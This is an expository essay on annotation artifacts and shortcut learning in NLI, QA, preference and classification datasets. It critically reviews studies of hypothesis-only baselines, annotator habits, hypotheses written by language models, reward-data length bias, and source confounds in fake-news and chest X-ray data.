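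None of the five words with the highest PMI for contradiction in SNLI occurs in more than 3.2% of the contradictions, so the classifier has to combine many small cues. Sentence length is a cue available in every hypothesis. The median neutral hypothesis has 9 tokens (words and punctuation marks), whereas 60% of entailed ones have 7 or fewer. Half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral, and about half of those with 5 or fewer are entailed. Annotators who write a neutral hypothesis by adding a purpose make the sentence longer, while those who write an entailed one by generalising usually leave details out.

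Gururangan and colleagues then tested whether ordinary NLI models, which read both sentences, benefit from these cues. They divided each test set into an "easy" part, which the hypothesis-only classifier had labeled correctly, and a "hard" part, which contained the rest. They trained three of the best models of the time on the full training data and scored them on each part. Liu and colleagues later scored RoBERTa and BERT, another pretrained language model, on the same hard part of SNLI. The easy scores in the last two rows are calculated from the other two columns.

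| Model | Full SNLI test | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% |
| BERT | 90.5% | about 96% | 80.3% |
| RoBERTa | 91.7% | about 96% | 82.7% |

DIIN, the best of the original three models, scores more than 20 points lower on the hard part. On matched MultiNLI, its accuracy drops from 87.6% to 64.1%. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that such models rely heavily on artifacts in the hypothesis.

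I think the gap shows less than that. A model that copied the hypothesis-only classifier would score zero on the hard part, which consists of the classifier's mistakes. DIIN gets nearly three quarters of it right, so it must be using the premise much of the time. The hard part also includes pairs that are difficult for other reasons, such as being mislabelled or ambiguous, and any model would do worse on those. Some of the 20 points surely reflect shortcuts, but we can't tell how many from this division. The same uncertainty applies to RoBERTa's smaller gap of about 13 points.

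Gururangan and colleagues warned that deleting the easy examples could create new artifacts.

### Workers copy the examples they are given

Workers may have taken some of their effort-saving recipes for writing sentences from the task instructions. SNLI's instructions illustrated the task with the caption "Two dogs are running through a field." The sample answers were "There are animals outdoors" for the true sentence, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" for the one that might be true, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" for the false one.

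Gururangan and colleagues noticed how closely the dataset resembles these samples. "Outdoors" and "animal" are both among the five words with the highest PMI for entailment, and the entailment sample also drops the number of dogs. "To catch a stick" is a purpose clause, the kind of addition that marks neutral hypotheses throughout SNLI. They think the example probably primed the workers. This is plausible, but the resemblance alone doesn't establish it, because someone looking for a more general word than "dog" would think of "animal" without the example.

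Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) provide better evidence from other datasets. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, they compared the instructions of 14 language benchmarks, most of them for question answering, with the data workers then wrote. For each benchmark, they identified the most frequent pattern of two or more words in the instruction examples. On average, that pattern appeared in 72.7% of the examples and 60.5% of the collected items.

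In the event-duration part of MC-TACO, a test of common sense about time, all three instruction examples began with "how long", and 87.6% of the collected questions have the same pattern. In Quoref, a reading-comprehension dataset, 36.4% of the instruction examples asked for the name of a person or thing. Workers used this pattern even more often, in 57% of the training questions and 60% of the test questions. Most of the other benchmarks also have similar shares in training and test, but ROPES, another reading-comprehension dataset, has its pattern in 74.1% of training questions and only 20.7% of test questions.

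To check whether "how long" is just how people ask about duration, Parmar and colleagues had graduate students write questions from the MC-TACO and Quoref instructions, with and without the examples. "How long" appeared in 68% of the duration questions written with the examples and 38% of those written without them. For Quoref's "what is the name", the shares were 32% and 8%. The students also varied their wording more without the examples, using 10 distinct patterns instead of 4 for MC-TACO and 9 instead of 5 for Quoref. Only ten people took part, and they weren't crowd workers, so the exact figures don't mean much. But the comparison varies the instructions while keeping the task the same, which counting words in a finished dataset can't do. The 38% also suggests that part of the pattern is natural and would remain even with better instructions.

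Unlike "nobody" in SNLI, which predicts a label, a pattern such as "how long" doesn't tell you the answer. Copying the examples instead makes the collected data narrower than the task. Parmar and colleagues tested how much this matters by fine-tuning models either only on questions with the pattern or on the whole training set, then scoring them separately on questions with and without the pattern. The table gives average F1 scores (out of 100) for two sizes of T5, a pretrained language model, over the six datasets on which they tried both.

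| Training questions | Model | Test questions with the pattern | Other test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the pattern only | T5-base | 52.6 | 44.0 |
| With the pattern only | T5-large | 54.5 | 50.0 |
| All | T5-base | 53.2 | 48.0 |
| All | T5-large | 54.8 | 53.4 |

Parmar and colleagues conclude that larger models are less sensitive to instruction patterns, which holds for T5 but less clearly for BART, another pretrained model. After training on all questions, BART-large scored 47.0 on questions with the pattern and 42.1 on the others, almost the same gap as BART-base's.

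Their most striking result concerns DROP, a dataset of questions that require arithmetic, where the pattern is "how many" followed by a word such as "yards" or "touchdowns". A specialised model trained only on such questions scored 75.7 on them and 31.8 on the rest. After training on all the questions, it scored 76.0 and 78.9. The low score therefore came from a lack of training on the other questions, not from their difficulty, and a test set containing only questions that fit the pattern would have hidden this.

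As a remedy, Parmar and colleagues suggest showing each worker a different random sample of examples from a varied and growing pool.

### Hypotheses people wrote and pairs people judged

If the cues come from asking people to write a sentence for a given label, datasets that people only labelled should have fewer of them. Poliak and colleagues compared ten NLI datasets in three groups. In the *elicited* datasets, workers wrote the hypotheses. In the *judged* datasets, workers only labelled pairs whose hypotheses came from elsewhere, usually from a program. The *recast* datasets came from software that turned existing data for other language tasks into NLI pairs. Poliak and colleagues trained a neural network on the hypotheses alone and compared its accuracy with that of always giving the most common label. The figures are accuracies on the test set, or on the matched development set for MultiNLI.

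| Group | Dataset | Pairs | Most common label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicited | SNLI | 550,000 | 34.3% | 69.0% |
| Elicited | MultiNLI | 425,000 | 35.5% | 55.5% |
| Judged | SciTail | 25,000 | 60.0% | 66.6% |
| Judged | JOCI | 30,000 | 57.3% | 62.6% |
| Judged | SICK | 10,000 | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| Judged | MPE | 10,000 | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| Judged | ADD-1 | 5,000 | 85.3% | 85.3% |
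| Recast | SPR | 150,000 | 65.4% | 86.6% |
| Recast | FN+ | 150,000 | 57.5% | 61.1% |
| Recast | DPR | 3,400 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The hypothesis-only model did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets. Its gains were large on both elicited datasets and no more than 7 points on any judged dataset, as one would expect if writing to order creates cues. Poliak and colleagues are more cautious and see no general trend by construction method.

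Removing the human writer doesn't guarantee clean data, since the recast datasets also contain cues. SPR has hypotheses such as "Experts were sentient", which is true, and "The campaign was sentient", which is false, and a reader can tell them apart without a premise. The hypothesis-only model beat the best published result on SPR, 80.6%, which came from a system that used the premises. The SPR cues at least reflect real knowledge about the world, whereas FN+ has a cue in its grammar. A program made the FN+ hypotheses by replacing words, and some replacements produced broken English, such as "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues checked samples of 50 sentences by hand. Where the model had correctly answered "entailed", 88% of the sentences were grammatical, compared with 20% where it had correctly answered "not entailed".

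The table may also make the judged datasets look better than they are, because dataset size is a confound. The four datasets on which the hypothesis-only model gained nothing all have 10,000 pairs or fewer, and the six on which it gained something all have at least 25,000. The model may have had too little data to find the cues. SICK, for example, does contain cues, since Gururangan and colleagues cite a 2014 paper by Lai and Hockenmaier that found negation and word overlap to be highly predictive of its labels.

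The fairest comparison is probably between SNLI and MPE, because both draw on the same collection of photo captions. MPE's hypotheses are simplified versions of captions that people wrote to describe photographs, with no label in mind. Poliak and colleagues listed the ten words most strongly tied to each label in both datasets. Each word on the SNLI lists appears with the same label at least 81% of the time. On the MPE lists, the figure is between 50% and 67% for most words and never exceeds 83%. The SNLI and MPE words occur about equally often, so this difference, unlike the difference in accuracy, is hard to attribute to SNLI's size. It supports the view that SNLI's cues come mainly from asking people to write hypotheses to fit a given label.

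### What a successful baseline leaves open

A hypothesis-only model's success doesn't show whether a model given both sentences uses the same cues, since the second model could learn from how the sentences relate instead. For this reason, *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which studies whether language models can find mistakes in records of other AI systems' work, edits cues directly to see whether the answers change.

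In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) argue that a model trained on only part of each input has to rely on the cues in that part, but a model trained on the full input may still learn to use the context, even though the same cues are present.

They tested the idea on RoBERTa, which scored 70% on SNLI from the hypotheses alone and 91% with both sentences. They picked test pairs that either the hypothesis-only model or a simple bag-of-words model got right, since these were the most likely to contain artifacts. Then they rewrote only the premise so that the correct label changed. In one pair, the hypothesis has a little girl riding her ox in a desert. The original premise puts her in a lush green field, which makes the hypothesis false, and the new premise puts her in the Sahara, which makes it true. They made 50 such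 edits for each of the six possible label changes, and a second person labelled the new pairs without knowing the intended answer.

| Old label → new label | RoBERTa's accuracy on the edited pairs |
|---|---|
| Contradiction → entailment | 90% |
| Contradiction → neutral | 78% |
| Neutral → contradiction | 78% |
| Entailment → neutral | 76% |
| Entailment → contradiction | 76% |
| Neutral → entailment | 42% |

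A model that used only the hypothesis would have given the same answer before and after each edit. RoBERTa usually changed its answer to the right one, so it clearly uses the premise. But the paper's title overstates the case. The average over the six rows is 73%, well below the 91% on ordinary test pairs, and the 42% contradicts the text's claim that accuracy was consistently above 70%. The row with 42% is where one would look for a shortcut, because a hypothesis with an added purpose or detail nearly always has the label "neutral" in SNLI. RoBERTa often seems to have kept predicting that label even when the new premise supported the detail. With only 50 pairs per row, though, I wouldn't give the smaller differences much weight.

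Rewriting premises by hand is slow. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* proposes automating this by replacing each premise with one from another, randomly chosen pair. Two unrelated sentences are nearly always neutral, so a model that had answered "entailment" or "contradiction" should change its answer. If it doesn't, it was probably relying on the hypothesis. On ten datasets covering four kinds of task, how much models ignored part of the input depended mainly on the dataset. GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, ignored part of the input more often when its prompt contained more worked examples, even though its test accuracy rose. But a random premise is a fairly easy test. A model can detect that a sentence about a barking dog is unrelated to the hypothesis and still miss the difference between a field and a desert.

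The artifacts in SNLI, which hasn't changed since 2015, are still measurable. In a single-author preprint, *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, Mathew (2026) trained ELECTRA-small on the hypotheses alone. The preprint gives this model's accuracy as 57.7% in the text and 45.8% in a table. Both are well above the 33.3% expected from guessing, but only the lower figure is consistent with the preprint's other results. Mathew also trained a second model on both premises and hypotheses, giving less weight to examples on which the hypothesis-only model was confident. This second model scored 89.1% and gave the same answer as the hypothesis-only model on 45.0% of the test pairs. If the hypothesis-only model were right 57.7% of the time, both models would be right, and so agree, on at least 46.8% of the pairs.

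Without the reweighting, the model that read both sentences scored 89.3% and agreed with the hypothesis-only model on 49.85% of pairs. Some agreement is expected because both models are sometimes right. If the hypothesis-only accuracy is 45.8% and the models' mistakes are unrelated, they would agree on about 44% of pairs. The ordinary model's agreement is 6 points above that and the reweighted model's is about 1 point above, so the ordinary model probably relies somewhat on the hypothesis. I would treat this as weak evidence of how much it does, because the preprint has inconsistencies and its figure on the choice of weighting is labeled as simulated in the caption. The evidence is still enough to show that SNLI's cues have not gone away.

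### What a failed baseline leaves open

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* uses a simple construction to prove that a hypothesis-only baseline can miss a cue split between the two sentences. Six code words, A to F, each carry no information about the label alone, but every permitted pair does. One goes in front of the premise and one in front of the hypothesis:

| Premise starts with | Hypothesis starts with B | Hypothesis starts with D | Hypothesis starts with F |
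|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each row and column contains each of the three labels once, so seeing only one of the code words doesn't help someone guess the label. Anyone who sees both can look up the answer without reading either sentence.

The earlier SNLI example of the crying boy and the camera is a milder version of this. In the same paper, BERT's accuracy on SNLI was 70.1% when it saw only the hypothesis and 74.6% when it also saw the last noun of the premise, which is 15% fewer errors.

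Gururangan and colleagues found another such cue by comparing the words in the two sentences. In 8.8% of SNLI's entailed pairs, every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, presumably because the worker just deleted some words from the caption. This is true of only 0.2% of the other pairs. Since the three labels are about equally common, a hypothesis made up entirely of words from the premise is entailed about 96% of the time. A model can apply this rule without using word order or meaning.

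People still take a failed baseline as evidence that a dataset is free of annotation cues. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which introduces an NLI dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports that two language models scored between 21% and 29% F1 without the premises and concludes that the dataset is robust against simple annotation artifacts. Scores below the 33.3% expected from guessing are a little suspicious. If F1 here is the average over three equally common labels, a model that always answered "neutral" because it had no premise would score about 17%, whatever cues the hypotheses contained. A more informative check would train a classifier on some of the hypotheses and their labels, so that it could learn the writers' habits, and add tests for cues that need both sentences, such as word overlap.

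## What happens when the same annotators write both splits

Thousands of workers produced the same cues because they followed the same instructions. Workers also have their own habits, which matter because a few people often write most of a dataset.

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three datasets for which they knew who had written each example: MultiNLI, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. The last two contain multiple-choice questions. Workers based each OpenBookQA question on a given science fact and each CommonsenseQA question on links between everyday concepts.

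| Dataset | Examples | Workers | Written by the most prolific worker | Written by the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 9.6% | 22% |
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 24% | 53% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 17.1% | 70% |

A random split puts examples from almost all of these people in both the training and test sets. If 20% of the examples go to the test set, the chance that a worker who wrote ten examples has all of them land there is $0.2^{10}$, or about one in ten million. So if a worker tends to make the correct option the longest, a model can learn this habit from the worker's training questions and use it on their test questions.

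### Three experiments with annotator identities

Geva and colleagues fine-tuned BERT in all three experiments. In the first, they prefixed each example with an ID for the annotator who wrote it. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI. The CommonsenseQA gain could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12), but the other two are statistically significant. The annotator's identity therefore helps a model answer examples from at least those two datasets.

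Ordinary test items don't come with the writer's name, so a model can benefit from knowing who wrote an item only if it recognises the writer from the text. In the second experiment, BERT had to classify each example as the work of one of the five most prolific workers or of someone else. Geva and colleagues calculated an F1 score for each worker, which is high only if the model finds most of that worker's examples and rarely attributes other people's to them. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.91 on CommonsenseQA, reached 0.8 for the top worker on OpenBookQA, and were all below 0.5 on MultiNLI.

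The third experiment used *annotator-disjoint* splits, in which no annotator contributes to both the training and test sets. For each dataset, Geva and colleagues held out each of the five most prolific annotators in turn, then each of five groups of five annotators who had written little. They compared the model's accuracy on each held-out set with its accuracy on a random split of the same size. The table lists the differences in percentage points. A negative number means the model did worse on examples from annotators it had not trained on.

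| Dataset | One prolific worker held out | Five occasional workers held out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | −13.5, −5.8, −0.9, +3.1, +8.2 | −23.3, −19.4, −14.7, −13.7, −12.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | −3.8, −2.8, +1.6, +4.2, +7.7 | −9.5, −6.1, +1.6, +1.8, +6.5 |
| MultiNLI | −3.0, −2.5, +0.8, +2.9, +4.6 | −4.6, −1.5, −1.1, +0.5, +2.5 |

The clearest result is in the OpenBookQA column on the right, where accuracy fell every time. The 23-point drop is based on only about 44 questions, so its exact size is unreliable, but five drops of more than 12 points are hard to attribute to chance. The equivalent CommonsenseQA figures have standard deviations of 7 to 11 points, too large to support any conclusion. The MultiNLI differences are more reliable because each group contains thousands of examples, but they are small and go in both directions.

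These comparisons mix the effect of a worker's habits with the difficulty of their questions. A worker who writes easy questions can raise the score even if the model wasn't trained on their work. To separate the two, Geva and colleagues moved 10%, 20% or 30% of a prolific worker's examples from the held-out set into the training set, and removed other examples to keep its size constant. If the questions were simply hard, this should make little difference. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, the model rapidly gained 10 to 20 points for all five workers, including those whose questions were already easier for it than average. A plus sign in the table therefore doesn't rule out personal cues. On MultiNLI the gains were marginal, which Geva and colleagues attribute to the dataset's size and the more even distribution of its examples across workers.

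### Guessing answers about television clips

TVQA contains 152,545 questions about short clips from television series, each with one correct answer and four wrong ones. In principle, answering them should require the clip. In *What Gives the Answer Away?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa on the questions and answers alone, and it got 48.9% right, compared with 20% for guessing. It got 46.6% even without the question, so most of the cues are in the answers.

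Yang and colleagues then took the ten most prolific of the 1,413 annotators. A model trained and tested on questions from all ten scored 50.6%. When they held out each annotator in turn and trained on the other nine, the score fell by between 1.7 and 20.6 points for nine of the ten. It rose by 23.2 points for the other, labelled w118, who they suggest asked questions similar to other people's.

The 50.6% is an average over all ten annotators, so it is a poor baseline for any one of them. A better one is the accuracy of a model that trained on other questions by the same annotator, which Yang and colleagues measured in a separate experiment. For four of the annotators, the two comparisons look like this:

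| Annotator | Trained on the same annotator | Trained on the nine others | Change from the 50.6% average |
|---|---|---|---|
| w118 | 90.0% | 73.8% | +23.2 |
| w14 | 64.5% | 48.9% | −1.7 |
| w24 | 31.4% | 30.5% | −20.1 |
| w313 | 24.6% | 30.0% | −20.6 |

On this view, w118 is no exception. Training on other annotators' questions lowered the model's score by about 16 points on w118's questions, and by about as much on w14's, where the reported drop was tiny. The two 20-point drops seem to reflect questions whose answers are hard for any model to guess. The models in the first column had only 1,980 training questions each, presumably fewer than those in the second, so the 16 points may understate how much personal habits help a model. Scores did drop in nine of the ten re-splits, but that count doesn't measure how many annotators leave personal cues.

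### Would more annotators help?

Geva and colleagues recommend keeping the test set's annotators out of the training set. Another remedy is to recruit more annotators, so that no one's habits dominate. Gardner and colleagues consider this informally with their rejection model. In the basic model, annotators reject a word only when it appears with one of the two labels, so their biases can't cancel. They therefore allow rejections with either label and give each annotator a separate set of rejection probabilities. The average bias for each word should then shrink towards zero as the number of annotators grows, provided these probabilities are uncorrelated across annotators. Part of the bias remains if they are correlated, for instance because everyone read the same instructions or shares the same social prejudices.

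A little algebra shows how the two parts behave. Suppose annotator $z$ writes a share $w_z$ of the examples containing some word, and in those examples the word leans towards a label by $c + u_z$. Here $c$ is a lean that all annotators share, and $u_z$ is a personal one, independent between people, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The lean in the whole dataset is then

$$c + \sum_z w_z u_z, \qquad \text{with variance } \sigma^2 \sum_z w_z^2.$$

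For $k$ equally productive annotators, the variance of the average personal lean is $\sigma^2/k$. Suppose the shared lean is 5 points and the personal leans have a standard deviation of 10. With 4 annotators, the personal leans typically add or subtract 5 points on average. With 400 annotators, they typically add or subtract only half a point, but the shared lean is still 5 points.

When people contribute unequally, the effective number of annotators in the formula is $1/\sum_z w_z^2$, which is smaller than the head count. If the shares in the first table hold for a given word, CommonsenseQA's 132 workers average out their habits only about as well as eight to ten equally productive workers would.

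Averaging across annotators can also hide a shortcut without removing it. Suppose one worker usually makes the correct option the longest and another usually makes it the shortest. Length may then predict nothing over the whole dataset, and a test that counts cues would miss it. But a model that recognises the first worker's style can still pick the longest option for that worker's questions, and the recognition scores on CommonsenseQA suggest that this is realistic. More annotators should weaken this effect too, since each leaves fewer examples to learn from.

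An annotator-disjoint split removes the advantage of training on the same annotators, but it leaves $c$ in both parts. Holding out MultiNLI's annotators changed the score by less than 5 points either way, yet many of its labels can still be predicted from the hypotheses alone. The hypotheses also predict many of the labels in SNLI, which had several times as many writers. On TVQA, scores on the ten annotator-disjoint splits average about 42%, still twice what guessing would give.

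Some of TVQA's cues also work on MovieQA, a similar dataset about films. Yang and colleagues trained RoBERTa on MovieQA, and it got 31.2% of the TVQA questions right without any video. When trained on TVQA and tested on MovieQA, it got 33.5%. Both scores are well above the 20% expected from guessing, so something does transfer, perhaps including common sense about what people do in stories. Yang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the tricks do not transfer, because both scores are lower than those of models trained and tested on the same dataset.

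### Language models as annotators

When a language model writes a whole dataset, it is in effect the only annotator. There are no other annotators whose habits could offset its own, and the data can't be split so that the training and test sets have different annotators.

In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave SNLI's original instructions to three language models from 2023: GPT-4, Llama-2 70b and Mistral 7b. Each model wrote hypotheses for about a third of SNLI's training premises. They then trained BERT on the hypotheses alone and tested it on hypotheses from each source. Guessing would give about 33% accuracy.

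| Trained on hypotheses by | SNLI workers | Llama-2 | Mistral | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI workers | 72% | 70% | 65% | 88% |
| Llama-2 | 58% | 91% | 70% | 81% |
| Mistral | 51% | 77% | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 73% | 68% | 96% |

On the diagonal, where the same writer supplied both splits, labels are much easier to predict from the language models' hypotheses alone than from the workers'. Proebsting and Poliak also read both sentences in 300 pairs from each source and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels, 89.7% of Llama-2's and 83.7% of Mistral's. BERT matched the labels at least as often without seeing a premise, so it was apparently detecting which kind of sentence the prompt had asked for, whether or not the language model had written one.

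The language models repeat themselves more than any crowd worker could. "Swimming in a pool" occurs in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, over a fifth of them. Mistral used "sitting on a bench" about as often. Some giveaway words, such as "catch" in Llama-2's neutral hypotheses and "couch" in Mistral's contradictions, come from the examples in the prompt. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025), an extended version of the study, adds that a simple word-counting classifier needs only ten words to pass 60% accuracy on each language model's data. With ten words from SNLI, the classifier barely beats always choosing the most common label.

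Testing on a different generator is the closest equivalent to an annotator-disjoint split. For Llama-2's hypotheses, this lowers the score from 91% to between 70% and 77%, depending on who wrote the training data, and every other figure in the table is also far above 33%. So testing on a second generator reveals some of the shortcuts learned from the first, but misses the many that both share. The SNLI workers' hypotheses contain them too. A classifier trained on those hypotheses does better on GPT-4's (88%) than on the workers' own (72%), perhaps because GPT-4 followed the same patterns more consistently. The language models may have seen SNLI in training, but they didn't simply copy it, since their hypotheses had little vocabulary in common with the workers' for the same premise and label.

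### Raters of AI responses

Developers also collect preference data, in which people compare two responses to the same request and choose the better one. They use these choices to train a *reward model*, which predicts what people will prefer, and then use that model to train a chatbot. If developers split the comparisons at random into training and test sets, both sets usually contain labels from the same raters.

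The simplest shortcut here is to choose the longer response. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, tested this rule on 5,000 comparisons from each of three datasets. Length ranked the preferred response higher with probability 0.609 on the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, 0.594 on WebGPT and 0.673 on the official test split of SHP, which uses human-written Reddit answers. Guessing would give 0.5.

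Length is a weaker cue on HH-RLHF as a whole. In the single-author preprint *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) found that the longer reply won in only 52.9% of all 8,552 test pairs. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) likewise concludes that length alone does not separate preferred from rejected replies well. The difference from the helpfulness part may arise because the full dataset includes unethical requests, for which raters tended to prefer a deflection.

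Formatting can matter as much. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analysed seven preference datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers. On LMArena, where members of the public vote on chatbot responses, headings, lists and bold type raised a response's predicted win rate by 19 points, even after the researchers controlled for length. In what amounts to a partial-input baseline, they also found that predictors based on text embeddings did no better with the request and both responses than with the responses alone. Movva and colleagues suggest that good responses often restate the important parts of a request, so the result doesn't prove that the request is irrelevant to the choice.

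A preference for long answers is not necessarily a fault either, since they may contain more of what people want. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the response designed to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of the human comparisons. *JudgmentBench* then reversed the lengths and asked the same people to judge again, but still could not separate a bias towards length from a preference for substance.

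Raters also differ from each other, as writers do. Movva and colleagues used a few examples from each rater to learn personal weights for features of the responses, which improved predictions of that rater's other choices. This resembles the annotator-identifier experiment, except that a personal taste in answers is not an error, and a developer may want to learn it. But it would be a mistake to assume that the predictions hold for new raters. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) makes a related point about an evaluation in which the same four simulated raters supplied both the training and the test preferences.

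Splitting by rater would test whether a reward model works for new people from the same pool, but it would not reveal tastes that the whole pool shares. These tastes can differ between pools. Movva and colleagues found that Reddit users favoured informal answers and jokes, while HH-RLHF raters marked them down.

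## When each label comes from a different source

Publishers, hospitals and devices leave traces in data, much as annotators do. People who build a dataset often find it easiest to take positive examples from one source and negative examples from another. Anything that identifies the source then also predicts the label.

### How a source becomes a cue

Suppose a team pools X-rays from hospitals A and B to train a pneumonia detector. Let $p$ be the share of the positive images that come from A, and $q$ the share of the negative images that come from A. Now consider a rule that uses nothing but the hospital and ranks every image from A above every image from B. Given a random positive image and a random negative one, it ranks them correctly if the positive image comes from A and the negative one from B. If both come from the same hospital, the rule can't separate them, which counts as half.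 Its AUROC is therefore

$$p(1-q) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[pq + (1-p)(1-q)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p-q).$$

If A supplies all the positives and B all the negatives, the rule scores a perfect 1. If pneumonia is equally common in both hospitals' images, then $p = q$ and the rule scores 0.5, however easy it is to tell the hospitals apart. A recognisable source is therefore a shortcut only when it correlates with the label. As with any other cue, a random split keeps $p$ and $q$ about the same in the training and test sets.

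### Reuters and the fake-news sites

The "Fake and Real News" corpus, also known as ISOT, is an extreme case. Its 21,417 real articles all come from Reuters, and its 23,481 fake ones come from outlets that fact-checking organisations had flagged. Published classifiers routinely score above 0.98 on it. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026), a single-author preprint with public code, investigates those scores.

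Each article's subject field contains "politicsNews" or "worldnews" if the article is real and one of six other values if it is fake, so a classifier that uses only this field gets every label right. A classifier could also rely on the agency's name, which appears in the text of 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. In addition, 19.4% of the articles in an uncleaned test set had exact copies in the training set.

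Verma removed all three and measured the effect with logistic regression, a linear classifier that here weighs words and word pairs. The scores are F1 for detecting fake articles.

| What the classifier received | F1 |
|---|---|
| Subject field only | 1.000 |
| Title and text | 0.9935 |
| The same, without duplicates | 0.9865 |
| The same, without the agency's name | 0.9886 |
| Without duplicates or the agency's name | 0.9814 |
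| Fully cleaned, only 543 training articles | 0.9334 |
| Fully cleaned, titles only | 0.9265 |
| Fully cleaned, without the 1,000 most heavily weighted words | 0.9263 |

Cleaning the text lowered the score by only 1.2 points. The words that still pointed to a real article included "said" and the days of the week, while "video", "featured image" and "getty images" pointed to a fake one. These words reflect how Reuters and the websites edit and publish their articles, not whether a story is true, and deleting individual words doesn't remove a publisher's style.

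More data of this kind or a better model wouldn't solve the problem. ISOT labels every Reuters article real and every article from the other outlets fake, so "Is this from Reuters?" and "Is this true?" always have the same answer. A model that learns to recognise Reuters articles can fit the training labels as well as one that learns to judge truth, and recognising Reuters is much easier from the text alone.

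### New topics and a new dataset

Verma trained classifiers on some subjects and tested them on others to see what happens when the style changes. The training set combined real articles with the subject "politicsNews" and fake articles from three subjects, and the test set combined real articles with the subject "worldnews" and fake articles from the other three. Verma also ran a separate test with a chronological split. The table compares the best of four linear classifiers with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Average precision measures how well a model ranks fake articles above real ones, without needing a cutoff.

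| Model | Test | F1 | F1 with 46.1% fake articles | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Random split | 0.9905 | 0.9905 | 0.9995 |
| Linear | Later articles | 0.9774 | 0.9914 | 0.9964 |
| Linear | New subjects | 0.8067 | 0.9427 | 0.9475 |
| DistilBERT | Random split | 0.9993 | 0.9993 | 1.0000 |
| DistilBERT | Later articles | 0.9922 | 0.9985 | 0.9999 |
| DistilBERT | New subjects | 0.2592 | 0.6886 | 0.8711 |

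The linear classifier's F1 fell by 18.4 points on new subjects. Fake articles made up 46.1% of the random test set but only 11.9% of the new-subject set, and F1 depends on that share. When Verma randomly removed real articles until the share was 46.1%, F1 rose by 13.6 points to 0.9427. Verma therefore attributes most of the drop to the changed class proportions and a decision threshold that no longer suited them.

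A classifier with the error rates from the random test would still have an F1 of about 0.973 if only 11.9% of the articles were fake. The test on later articles, 11.3% of which were fake, confirms that the proportions alone do little damage. The change of subject raised the share of real articles wrongly flagged from 0.6% to about 5.5%, and the proportions magnified the effect of these errors. Since real articles outnumbered fake ones by more than seven to one, the false alarms made up 30% of everything the classifier flagged.

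Contrary to Verma's description, average precision depends on class proportions, since a random ranking scores about the share of fake articles. But average precision fell only 0.3 points on later articles, where that share was nearly the same as in the test on new subjects, so most of the 5.2-point drop on new subjects must have another cause.

DistilBERT did better than the other model on the random split but much worse on new subjects, where it flagged nearly every fake article and about 77% of the real ones. Over five training runs, its average precision never exceeded 0.9232. Its validation F1 of 0.9995 didn't reveal the problem because the validation articles came from the training subjects.

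Verma's explanation is that a more capable model fits the publishers' style more closely and so loses more when that style changes. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of capability, because DistilBERT also received punctuation and digits, which Verma had stripped from the linear classifier's input. Verma argues that this favours DistilBERT and so can't explain its worse result. But punctuation is part of a publisher's style, so it may have supplied extra cues that failed on the new subjects.

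Finally, Verma trained the models on all of ISOT and tested them on LIAR, a collection of political statements rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Their AUROC was between 0.54 and 0.57, barely above guessing, and every model was less accurate than one that always answered "real". The LIAR statements average 18 words and the ISOT articles over 400, so the change of format may account for some of the failure. Even so, the result is not evidence that the models had learned much about truth.

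### Pneumonia and the hospital

In medical data, each source usually supplies both labels, but the proportions differ between sources. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital, 34.2% were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana University's network. Mount Sinai's patients were sicker, which explains part of the difference, but its labels also counted cases in which a radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

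Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the positives and 20% of the negatives in the combined Mount Sinai and NIH images. By the formula above, predicting from the hospital alone gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.861 on the pooled test set for a rule that used only each hospital's average pneumonia rate.

They then trained DenseNet-121, a standard image network, on images from both hospitals. It scored 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai test images alone and 0.733 on the NIH ones alone. Telling the hospitals apart helps only when the test set includes both, so the lower separate scores suggest that the network was telling them apart. It scored 0.815 on images from Indiana, which it had not trained on.

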